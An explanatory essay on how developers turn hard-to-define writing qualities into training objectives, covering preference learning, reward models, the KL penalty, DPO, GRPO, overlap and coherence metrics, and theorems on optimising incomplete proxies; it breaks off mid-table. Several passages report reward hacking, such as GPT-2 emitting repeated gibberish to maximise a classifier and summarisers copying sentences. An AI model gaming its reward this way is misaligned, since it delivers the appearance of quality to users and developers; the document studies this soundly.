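# Specifying objectives for text generation that cannot be formally defined: length, coherence and other qualities of writing

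## Text generation, preferences and rewards

Language models are programs that developers train to generate text people find good. For some tasks, such as addition, a few lines of code can define "good", but most writing has no such definition. Readers can often tell which of two explanations is clearer without being able to state a rule for choosing. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used thousands of these judgements at a time to train language models.

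Length is a good place to see the difficulty. Suppose someone asks a model why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer takes 40 words:

> Leaves are green because of chlorophyll, which the tree breaks down as the days shorten. Yellow pigments that were already there then show through, but many trees make new red pigment in autumn from the leaf's sugar.

Another answer, 200 words long, names the pigments, explains that the tree takes nitrogen back from the leaf before the leaf falls, adds that cool, sunny autumns bring stronger reds, and mentions that biologists still disagree about what the red pigment is for. A parent with a four-year-old wants the short answer, and a student revising for a biology exam wants the long one. A program can count the words in each answer, but the count doesn't determine which is better, because that depends on who asked.

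### What imitation leaves out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the steps:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

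The probability of a response falls as the response gets longer, and does not measure its quality. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 40 tokens has a probability of about 1.5%, and one of 200 tokens has a probability of about 7 in ten billion.

In pre-training, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large collection of text, mostly from the web. The model learns to imitate this text, so it responds to a prompt by continuing it as a document. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered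 in two sentences.

The web also contains both good and bad writing, and training a model to imitate it does not distinguish between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have information about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. Pre-training also scores one token at a time, while *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) points out that almost every evaluation covers the entire output. For example, a paragraph that repeats the previous one can consist entirely of probable tokens.

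### From backflips to text

Reinforcement learning can train a program on whole outputs. The program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes to receive more of it. Someone has to supply the reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) took on tasks where no one knew how to write it, such as making a simulated robot do backflips. The researchers watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second neural network learned to predict their choices, and its output served as the reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The team used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

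The same work includes an early example of a learned reward going wrong. When the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of what mattered from those early clips. As a result, the program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, continued excerpts from books, and people picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. After training on about 5,000 of these choices, the model produced continuations that readers preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. For happy continuations, the team also trained a model without the human choices, rewarding it for text that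 scored well on a classifier that recognises positive Amazon reviews. The classifier was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people want. Readers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier 77% of the time.

Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 choices, the models became "smart copiers", as Ziegler and colleagues call them, and copied whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 84% of cases, but they liked the output of a program that just copies the first three sentences even more. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. Copying is also quick to check, so some labellers may have used it as a shortcut. The judgements were also noisy. Two of the researchers,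 choosing independently from the same four texts, agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### The preference pipeline

By 2022, when OpenAI published InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the method had settled into a standard sequence of steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the pre-trained model to predict those responses token by token. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for this step. The model is still learning by imitation, but from better material, and it learns to answer questions instead of extending them.

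Next, the fine-tuned model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Comparing responses is easier than writing them. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, observes that people can reliably recognise the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. Developers then train a reward model on the comparisons. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer.

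In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards the high-scoring responses. The language model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this final step. Training recipes have since added many more stages, and some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and merge their skills into one, but these components are still in use.

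### Turning choices into scores

A comparison records only which text won. To get from there to a number, reward models mostly rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of response y to a given prompt, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Only the difference matters, so scores of 0 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 100 and 101.

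Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the developers compute a loss,

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjust the model to lower its average. If the model puts the chosen text ahead by 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it puts the rejected text ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. People also slip, even when one option is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given choice was random.

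The formula makes the reward model treat preferences as consistent. If text A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Lambert notes that actual preferences can be circular, drift over time and change with how someone frames the question.

The two answers about autumn leaves also show a problem with combining the preferences of different readers. Suppose half the labellers judge as parents and half as students. The vote splits evenly, so the best-fitting gap is zero and the reward model scores the two texts equally, even though every labeller had a firm opinion. With three parents to each student, the gap becomes ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the short answer, and the same gap applies when a student later types the prompt. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it cannot take account of who is asking unless the prompt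 mentions it.

The reward is therefore also a proxy. It combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labellers' habits, into one number. Lambert and Calandra report that reward models typically reach at most 60–75% accuracy in predicting choices they were not trained on. Some of the errors must come from disagreement between people, since a single score cannot match both sides.

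### Reward minus a penalty

If the reward were exactly what people wanted, the policy could chase it without limit. Because it is an approximation, the standard objective includes a brake:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π generates, and E the average over prompts and responses. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. If the policy has made a response 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the log ratio for that response is about 3, which lowers its reward by about 3β.

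The constant β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best possible policy under this objective has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

If the reference model assigns the same probability to two responses and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy at β = 1 produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other. The ratio is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. So when β is small, a modest difference in reward makes the policy choose the higher-scoring response over the other almost every time, even if the difference comes from an error in the reward model.

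Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to maximise the Amazon-review classifier's score without a KL penalty. One continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Such text scored highly, though no reader would call it happy or even coherent. In their experiments with human choices, the labellers judged only style, so the reward did not cover coherence. The researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic by holding the model close to the reference model.

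A programming error in the same project separated the effects of the reward and the penalty. It flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and overnight the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text however innocent the opening. The penalty preserves fluency but does not measure whether the text is good in other ways.

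### DPO, GRPO and best-of-n

The original pipeline used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm for its last step. Three other procedures recur in work on writing quality. All four count as preference optimisation when the training signal comes from comparisons between responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's. Developers can then train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

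*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO generates several responses to the same prompt and grades each by subtracting the group's mean reward from its own reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four responses earn 1 and two earn 0, the first pair gets +1 and the second pair −1, and training makes the first pair more likely. GRPO therefore doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. That network is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

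In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but it takes n times as much computation per answer. Like training, it can also favor responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

DPO and GRPO can also make responses longer or shorter for reasons that lie in their own formulas, apart from anything the labellers preferred.

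### Tasks with and without a checker

All of these procedures except DPO accept a reward from any source, and for some tasks a short program can supply it. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward for a mathematical answer is 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. A program can also reward computer code that passes a test. Researchers call these rewards verifiable, and they account for much of the recent growth in training. Whether an answer is correct does not depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty when training with verifiable rewards, partly because these rewards are less prone to exploitation.

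No program can look up whether one poem is better than another. In his lecture on preferences, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two leading models of early 2025, and asks which is better. Developers have to rely on such comparisons or on a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or another language model uses to score the text.

Many requests combine a requirement that simple code can check with a quality that it can't. Lambert's example is a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean, all in lowercase. One line of code can detect capital letters, which makes it possible to build comparisons automatically by pairing a response that obeys the instruction with one that doesn't. But that check doesn't measure whether the description is worth reading, so a dull one in lowercase would pass.

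## Deciding which qualities can be written as a rule

Before collecting any comparisons, a developer has to decide which of the qualities they want in a text can be checked by a simple program. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners make this decision while writing automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets and described each in a sentence. The practitioners generally wanted code to check the format, count things and look for particular phrases. They wanted another language model to judge fuzzier criteria, and one participant chose this whenever they couldn't think of a Python function to use.

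A program can check whether a text is in Markdown or has fewer than 200 words, but someone still has to decide exactly what the rule is. Every participant wanted a rule against hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the "#" character and so suited only the second participant.

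Length, repetition and sentence complexity are harder to write as rules. A program can measure them exactly, but nobody can say in general what the number should be. One participant planned to plot the word counts of a batch of outputs and read the unusual ones to see whether they rambled. For repetition, some developers forbid a model to repeat any three-word sequence. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, point out that this also blocks deliberate repetition, such as a refrain, and doesn't stop a model from repeating itself in other words.

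Matching the statistics of human writing is not enough either. Holtzman's team had several programs continue passages from novels. In the human continuations, 73.3% of the words were distinct, compared with 73.4% and 73.8% for two of the programs. Readers preferred the first program's text in only 17% of comparisons and the second's in 63%. The first program's continuations were about a third shorter than the second's, which makes it easier to avoid repeating words.

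Coherence, relevance, voice and interest have no agreed measure. A text is coherent if its parts connect and form a whole that the reader can follow. A program can count connecting words such as "therefore", but a writer can put "therefore" between two unrelated sentences.

### Why some qualities resist definition

The right response often depends on facts that the request leaves out. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to test language models. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some queries in more than one category. The missing facts can include the purpose of the question, the reader's expertise and how long an answer they want.

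The team then gave judges some of these facts. Language models wrote follow-up questions and answers for 1,881 queries. If someone asked whether coffee was good for them, for example, a follow-up could be "Do you have high blood pressure?" Knowing the answers raised agreement by about 3–10 percentage points among AI judges and, on a smaller sample, 3–5 points among people. In some cases, it also reversed the ranking of two models.

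Context matters, but a rule can account for it by taking the reader as an input. For example, it could allow 50 words for the parent of a four-year-old and 200 for a biology student. Giving people the same context raised their agreement by only a few points, so missing context is probably not the main obstacle.

The effect of one feature of a text also depends on the others. The philosopher Frank Sibley, in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), points out that regular metre and rhyme make one poem powerful and another monotonous. A simple checklist can't represent this, because it gives each feature a fixed number of points, so a feature that helps one text must help every text. A formula that allows for it needs terms for combinations of features, and twenty yes-or-no features already form 190 pairs and more than a million complete combinations. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool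 for building scoring rules from examples, notes that rules become more complex as texts become more varied, because the rules have to cover interacting criteria and edge cases. This is a good argument against short checklists but not against formulas in general, since neural networks are formulas that combine features in this way.

A further reason is that people may not know what they are responding to. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), uses the example of recognising a friend's face. People can do this at a glance, but any description they could give would fit millions of other faces. The British police therefore kept a file of 550 pictures of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and asked witnesses to pick the closest matches. A witness could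 choose the right chin without being able to describe it, much as a labeller can choose the better of two texts without being able to explain why.

Polanyi's claim leaves open that someone could find the rule. A study of a cyclist's movements might reveal how the cyclist balances, even though the cyclist could ride before anyone did the study. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) applies a similar idea to preferences. A language model receives pairs of texts and people's choices between them, then proposes principles that might explain the choices. The researchers keep the principles that help a model reproduce the choices. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) identifies two difficulties with this approach. Different models find different principles in the same data, and a list of principles does not specify how to combine them into a decision.

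Shankar's team also found a problem slightly different from Polanyi's. Their participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. The researchers call this criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among experts and lay users, and raises the question of how far people were refining their standards and how far they were just reacting to the outputs in front of them. If they were reacting, even a perfect interview beforehand could not have produced the full list of criteria, because some of them did not exist yet.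 Nine people in sessions of about an hour are weak evidence for this, though the Shankar study notes that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read students' work.

Readers also disagree, as the parent and the student do about the autumn leaves, but each of them could have their own rule. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using language models as judges, notes that different scoring criteria for summaries capture different ideas of what a good summary is. A shared definition has to favor some of these ideas over others, but disagreement doesn't show that a definition is impossible. Agreement doesn't show that one is available either, since a whole family can agree on which photograph shows their grandmother without being able to say how they know.

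### Sibley's argument

Sibley makes the stronger claim that no list of a text's non-aesthetic features, however long, guarantees that an aesthetic term such as "tightly knit" applies to it. This would hold even if all readers agreed and could describe every detail of the text. Aesthetic terms, which also include "moving", "trite", "unified", "balanced" and "integrated", take some sensitivity to apply. Non-aesthetic features don't, since anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can see, for example, that a novel has many characters. Whether a poem is tightly knit still depends on its non-aesthetic features, and it is fair to ask which ones.

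A description of something's features can settle whether some concepts apply to it, but not whether it is delicate. A shape with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but being good at chess can only count in favour of it, and with enough evidence of this kind nobody could deny that a person is intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud cancels it. Pale colours and gentle curves often go with delicacy, but they go equally well with insipidity, so a full description of a vase in these terms leaves open whether it is delicate or insipid. Similarly, short sentences and plain words are typical of both clear and dull prose.

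Sibley argues that even if we had a name for every shade, the same shade could make one painting delicate and spoil another, so the problem is not only complexity or a shortage of words. In glassware, thinner often means more delicate, but Sibley considers such exceptions marginal.

Ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic term. A painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. Similarly, a program can reject a string of random letters as incoherent, even without a rule for recognising coherence.

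The argument applies more to qualities such as "tightly knit" and "moving", which are Sibley's own examples, than to others. Information density, the amount of content per word, seems more like intelligence, because nobody can reasonably deny that a short passage is dense if every sentence gives the reader a new and relevant fact.

### A reward model is also a formula

A strong objection is that "cannot be formally defined" is false if it means that no function exists. A reward model is a formal function, because it computes its score from tokens, which a program can identify without judging the writing, and it predicts people's judgements better than chance. Some such function had to exist, because there are finitely many texts below any given length. A table of one reader's verdicts on all of them would completely define that reader's taste, although nobody could write it out.

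Sibley considered a person without taste who studies many examples, works out some generalisations and often says the right thing. A reward model is in a similar position. Sibley thought that this person guesses that a vase is delicate without seeing it, and that a slight change in the vase could make the guess wrong. Whether the guesser perceives delicacy makes little difference to training, which only needs the right score. The warning about slight changes matters more, because training alters the text in whatever way raises the score. But researchers can measure how often a reward model gives a changed text the wrong score, and a better model might do so less often.

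Nobody can write a short definition of coherence or interest in advance and endorse it as what they meant. A reward model is not such a definition, because it can have billions of parameters and developers can only fit it after people have judged samples of writing. Nobody can confirm that the model describes good writing by reading its parameters, so developers have to try it on examples. When the rule is a limit of 200 words, however, anyone can see all of it and object before training starts.

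### Overlap with a reference

Researchers have tried to write short definitions all the same. One approach is to ask a person for a good text and measure how closely the model's text matches it. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries, counts shared n-grams, or runs of n words:

ROUGE-n = (n-grams in the reference that also appear in the candidate) / (n-grams in the reference)

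Suppose the reference is "Leaves turn yellow because the tree breaks down chlorophyll."

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves turn chlorophyll because the tree breaks down yellow. | 100% | 63% |
| The green pigment goes and the yellow shows through. | 22% | 0% |

The nonsense sentence scores much higher than the reasonable paraphrase. This version of the formula also favours longer candidates, because adding words to a candidate cannot lower its score. Other versions correct for this by also measuring how much of the candidate appears in the reference.

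Overlap with a reference text is more useful when there are few good ways to say something, as in translating a simple sentence. It works badly for open-ended writing. When Holtzman's team had programs continue hotel reviews, their own system scored 1.7 out of 100 on BLEU, an overlap measure from machine translation, and an ordinary language model scored 1.94. Readers preferred the team's system, by 47% to 34%.

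### Coherence as a pattern of mentions

Other researchers looked for coherence in the text itself. In centering theory, which Barbara Grosz, Aravind Joshi and Scott Weinstein set out in 1995, the things a sentence mentions are ranked by prominence, and in English the subject usually ranks highest. The centre of a sentence is the most prominent thing in the previous sentence that the new sentence mentions again. The text is smoothest when the centre stays the same from one sentence to the next and is the most prominent thing in the new sentence. It is less smooth when the centre stays the same but something else is more prominent, and roughest when the centre changes.

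Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata used a related idea in the entity grid, which they developed between 2005 and 2008. A program makes a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each thing the text mentions. In each cell it enters S if the thing is a subject, O if it is an object, X if it has any other role and a dash if the sentence does not mention it. For the text "The tree breaks down chlorophyll. It keeps the nitrogen. The leaf falls.", the column for the tree contains S, S and a dash, because "it" in the second sentence refers to the tree.

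| Sentence | tree | chlorophyll | nitrogen | leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – |
| 2 | S | – | O | – |
| 3 | – | – | – | S |

The columns contain eight steps from one sentence to the next. For example, one of the eight is S to S and two are O to dash. Barzilay and Lapata described each text by these proportions and trained a model to use them to tell original articles from copies with the sentences shuffled. The model picked the original close to 90% of the time.

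But incoherent text from a language model doesn't usually look like shuffled sentences. If a model writes "The tree breaks down chlorophyll" five times, every step in the tree column is S to S, and the passage counts as perfectly smooth under centering. Yet "The power failed at six. Dinner was cold sandwiches" makes sense to any reader, though the two sentences mention nothing in common. Both methods also look only at links between nearby sentences, so an essay can satisfy them without ever reaching a point.

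### Grice's maxims as separate scores

Instead of one measure, Holtzman and colleagues used several. They took their criteria from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation expect each other to give the right amount of information, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. The team trained four small models, called discriminators, to detect failures of this kind, and used them to guide a recurrent neural network, a type of language model that is now mostly history. The system looked for the continuation y of a passage x with the highest value of

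f(x, y) = log P(y | x) + λ₁s₁(x, y) + λ₂s₂(x, y) + λ₃s₃(x, y) + λ₄s₄(x, y).

P is the language model's probability, each s is a discriminator's score, and each λ is a weight that the system learned by comparing its own continuations with human ones.

The relevance discriminator learned, without a definition of relevance, to score the true continuation of a passage above one from a different passage. The discriminators for repetition and word choice learned to score human continuations above the language model's own. All three used the same kind of loss as a reward model. The fourth discriminator, trained on labelled pairs of sentences, penalised a sentence that contradicted an earlier one or merely followed from it.

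To see what each discriminator contributed, the team added them to the language model one at a time and asked readers to compare the resulting hotel reviews with those of the language model alone.

| Added to the language model | Readers preferred the new text | Readers preferred the original model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 50% | 27% |
| Contradiction | 39% | 41% |
| Relevance | 36% | 42% |
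| Word choice | 38% | 38% |
| All four | 47% | 34% |

Each discriminator improved the quality it targeted, at least slightly. Readers rated the text from the relevance discriminator as more relevant, for example, but did not like it better overall. Only the repetition discriminator clearly helped by itself, and adding the other three brought no further gain. With 100 examples per comparison, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Repetition was the original model's most obvious fault, so a model with other faults might benefit from other discriminators.

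The combined system still wrote sentences that made sense individually but did not build on each other. One review switched from "we" to "I" partway through and recommended the hotel twice in different words. Readers preferred the system's continuations of the novels to the real ones, by 53% to 29%. The real continuations were often more surprising and referred to earlier parts of the book, and the researchers found it hard to get paid online workers to spend much time on each example.

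### Probability as quality

A language model trained on good writing gives a probability to every possible text, and that probability might serve as a definition of quality. The best translation of a sentence would then be the most probable one. Finding it was the official goal of machine translation systems for years. The systems could not check every possible translation, so they used beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only a few of the most probable beginnings at each step.

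*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that is certain to find a translation model's most probable translation. Adding a token can't raise a text's probability, so the search can abandon any beginning that is already less probable than a complete translation it has found. In a test on 2,169 sentences translated from English to German, beam search with ten candidates missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, yet it scored 30.3 on BLEU. The most probable translations scored 2.1, and 51.8% of them were empty.

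This is less strange given how quickly a translation's probability shrinks with length. A translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of about 0.0008, so it is less probable than the empty translation if the model assigns a probability of even 0.001 to stopping immediately. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all of those above 40 tokens.

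Even after the researchers ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the original, many of the most probable ones were still much too short. They also tried a common correction, dividing the log-probability by the length. On the subset of sentences they used for this test, the top-ranked translations then had about the right length, but probability was still not a good measure of quality, since these translations scored 36.4, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search without the correction.

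These are old systems, and for a stronger one in the same study, the empty translation was the most probable output for only 25.8% of sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) still describes the empty output as commonly the most probable. Chatbots mostly avoid the problem because they draw tokens at random instead of searching for the most probable response.

### Defining bad writing

It may be easier to say what is wrong with a text than what makes one good. People use the word "slop" for poor text that seems to come from AI. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the word. Nine of them mentioned relevance, seven factual accuracy, seven repetition and six coherence. The team used the answers to draw up a list of seven kinds of fault: low information density, irrelevance,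 factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and the wrong tone. They counted excessive length as a fault of tone.

Three professional copy-editors read news articles and short answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop, then highlighted its faults. They hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. κ can understate agreement when one label is uncommon, but a measure less sensitive to this gave only 0.07 to 0.21. Yet 64–80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with passages another had highlighted. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and editors who highlight a lot will overlap anyway, but it suggests that editors can object to the same sentences and still disagree about whether the whole text is slop.

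Texts with more highlighted faults were more likely to get the label, and all seven faults helped predict it. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor, followed by low density and tone. But the editors agreed much less about which texts had irrelevant material (0.24 on the less sensitive measure) than about which had factual errors (0.75). They also gave their verdict on each text before marking its faults, so some may have looked for faults to justify it.

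Which faults mattered depended on the kind of text. In news articles, they were mainly incoherence, tone, irrelevance, low density and bias. In answers to search queries, which averaged 55 words, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. A single set of weights would therefore be wrong for one or the other.

Shaib and colleagues found no reliable automatic measure of relevance or coherence. GPT-5, given the editors' full instructions, labelled 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about 34%, and its agreement with them was no better than chance. Simple statistical models did somewhat better using only grammatical features, such as how deeply phrases are nested. Given one text that was slop and one that was not, the best of these models would identify the slop about 68% of the time. These grammatical features were not among the seven faults, and the researchers suggest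 that readers may respond to them without being able to identify them.

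## What optimisation does to a quality left out of the objective

Any reward that a developer writes down or learns from comparisons will give some qualities slightly the wrong weight and leave others out. Leaving a quality out is often much worse, because training can then sacrifice it without limit.

Suppose an answer of n sentences is worth 6·ln(n) − 0.5n to its reader. The first term is the value of the content, which grows more slowly as the answer gets longer, and the second is a deduction for the reader's time. The best length is 12 sentences, because the content of a thirteenth would add slightly less than the 0.5 deducted for reading it. A proxy that measures only the value of the content keeps rising beyond 12 sentences.

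| Sentences | Proxy: 6·ln(n) | True value: 6·ln(n) − 0.5n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| 24 | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 24.6 | −5.4 |

A proxy that includes the reader's time but gives it the wrong weight does far less damage than one that leaves it out. If the proxy subtracts 0.25 per sentence, half the correct amount, the highest-scoring answer has 24 sentences and is still worth 7.1. If it subtracts nothing, no length scores highest, and the answer can grow for as long as training continues.

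A fixed target of 12 sentences doesn't solve the problem either. An answer of n sentences to a simpler question might be worth ln(n) − 0.5n, which is highest at 2 sentences and 3.2 lower at 12.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so at some point more of one means less of another. The person gives an AI system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as it can.

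Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designer puts only those two in the proxy. Maximising the proxy gives revenue and engagement about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the system started with plenty of diversity and well-being, its users may end up worse off than before.

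As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can give up some of it to get more of a rewarded one. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its minimum.

This isn't always a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee a disaster. First, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This is true, for example, if each attribute becomes less valuable relative to the resources it uses as the person gets more of it, and a few technical conditions hold. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of value, however low, maximising the proxy eventually takes the person to that level or below, regardless of which attributes the proxy includes or which optimisation method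 the system uses.

### How far the conditions hold for text

Some of these conditions plausibly hold for text. Adding content takes more of the reader's time, and extra detail tends to become less useful as an answer grows, because a sensible writer puts the important facts first.

Other conditions may well not hold. A reader can stop after the twelfth sentence, and developers can cap the length of a response, so the time a reader spends may have a limit. With a cap of 24 sentences, a model that maximised content alone would still produce an answer worth 7.1.

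Qualities don't always compete, either. Cutting a repeated paragraph can make an essay clearer, more coherent and quicker to read. The theorem allows for such gains, but it concerns what happens after they run out. If a quality uses nothing that the rewarded qualities need, giving it up doesn't increase the reward. For example, a model can include more facts without abandoning British spelling.

It is also unclear whether a reward learned from comparisons omits the reader's time. Labellers have to read both texts, so they may reject one because it is tiresome. The reward would then give time too little weight, which is a milder error than giving it none. But someone who is paid to read may mind a long answer less than a busy user does.

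### Updating the proxy and limiting the change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can help. One is to prevent the system from changing anything the proxy omits. If the proxy also assigns the right value to the attributes it includes, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. For text, this could mean holding each answer at its current length while training improves the content. That would rule out the 60-sentence answer, but it would also keep a 3-sentence answer at 3 sentences when 12 would be better. A quality that nobody can measure, such as coherence, is even harder to hold constant.

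The other change is to update the proxy as the system works. This requires the person to know how much value each attribute gains from a little more of the resource, which the paper calls its sensitivity. In the example, when an answer has n sentences, one more adds about 6/n in content and subtracts 0.5 in time. The gain in content is 2 at 3 sentences, 0.5 at 12 and 0.1 at 60. If the proxy always covers the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the proxy are sure to improve the true value too. A developer could therefore stop rewarding content once answers reach about 12 sentences.

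This guarantee assumes that the system gives up omitted attributes only to gain rewarded ones. Without that assumption, the person's safest choice is to switch the system off immediately. A language model can easily violate the assumption by padding an answer, which takes the reader's time and adds no content. The guarantee also requires the person to notice which attribute matters most at each stage.

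Updating alone can also fail to reach the best outcome. Combining the two changes does reach it in theory. At each step, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others fixed.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Developers might hope to find a proxy that needs no updating. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

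In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. In this case, a proxy is unhackable if the rooms it omits are together worth no more than any single room it counts.

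But this robot follows a fixed plan, while a language model draws its responses at random. Suppose a great answer is worth 3, an adequate one 1 and a bad one 0, and that the proxy gives 1 to both great and adequate answers and 0 to bad ones. It never scores a worse answer above a better one. Now compare two models:

| Model | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Great half the time, bad half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 |
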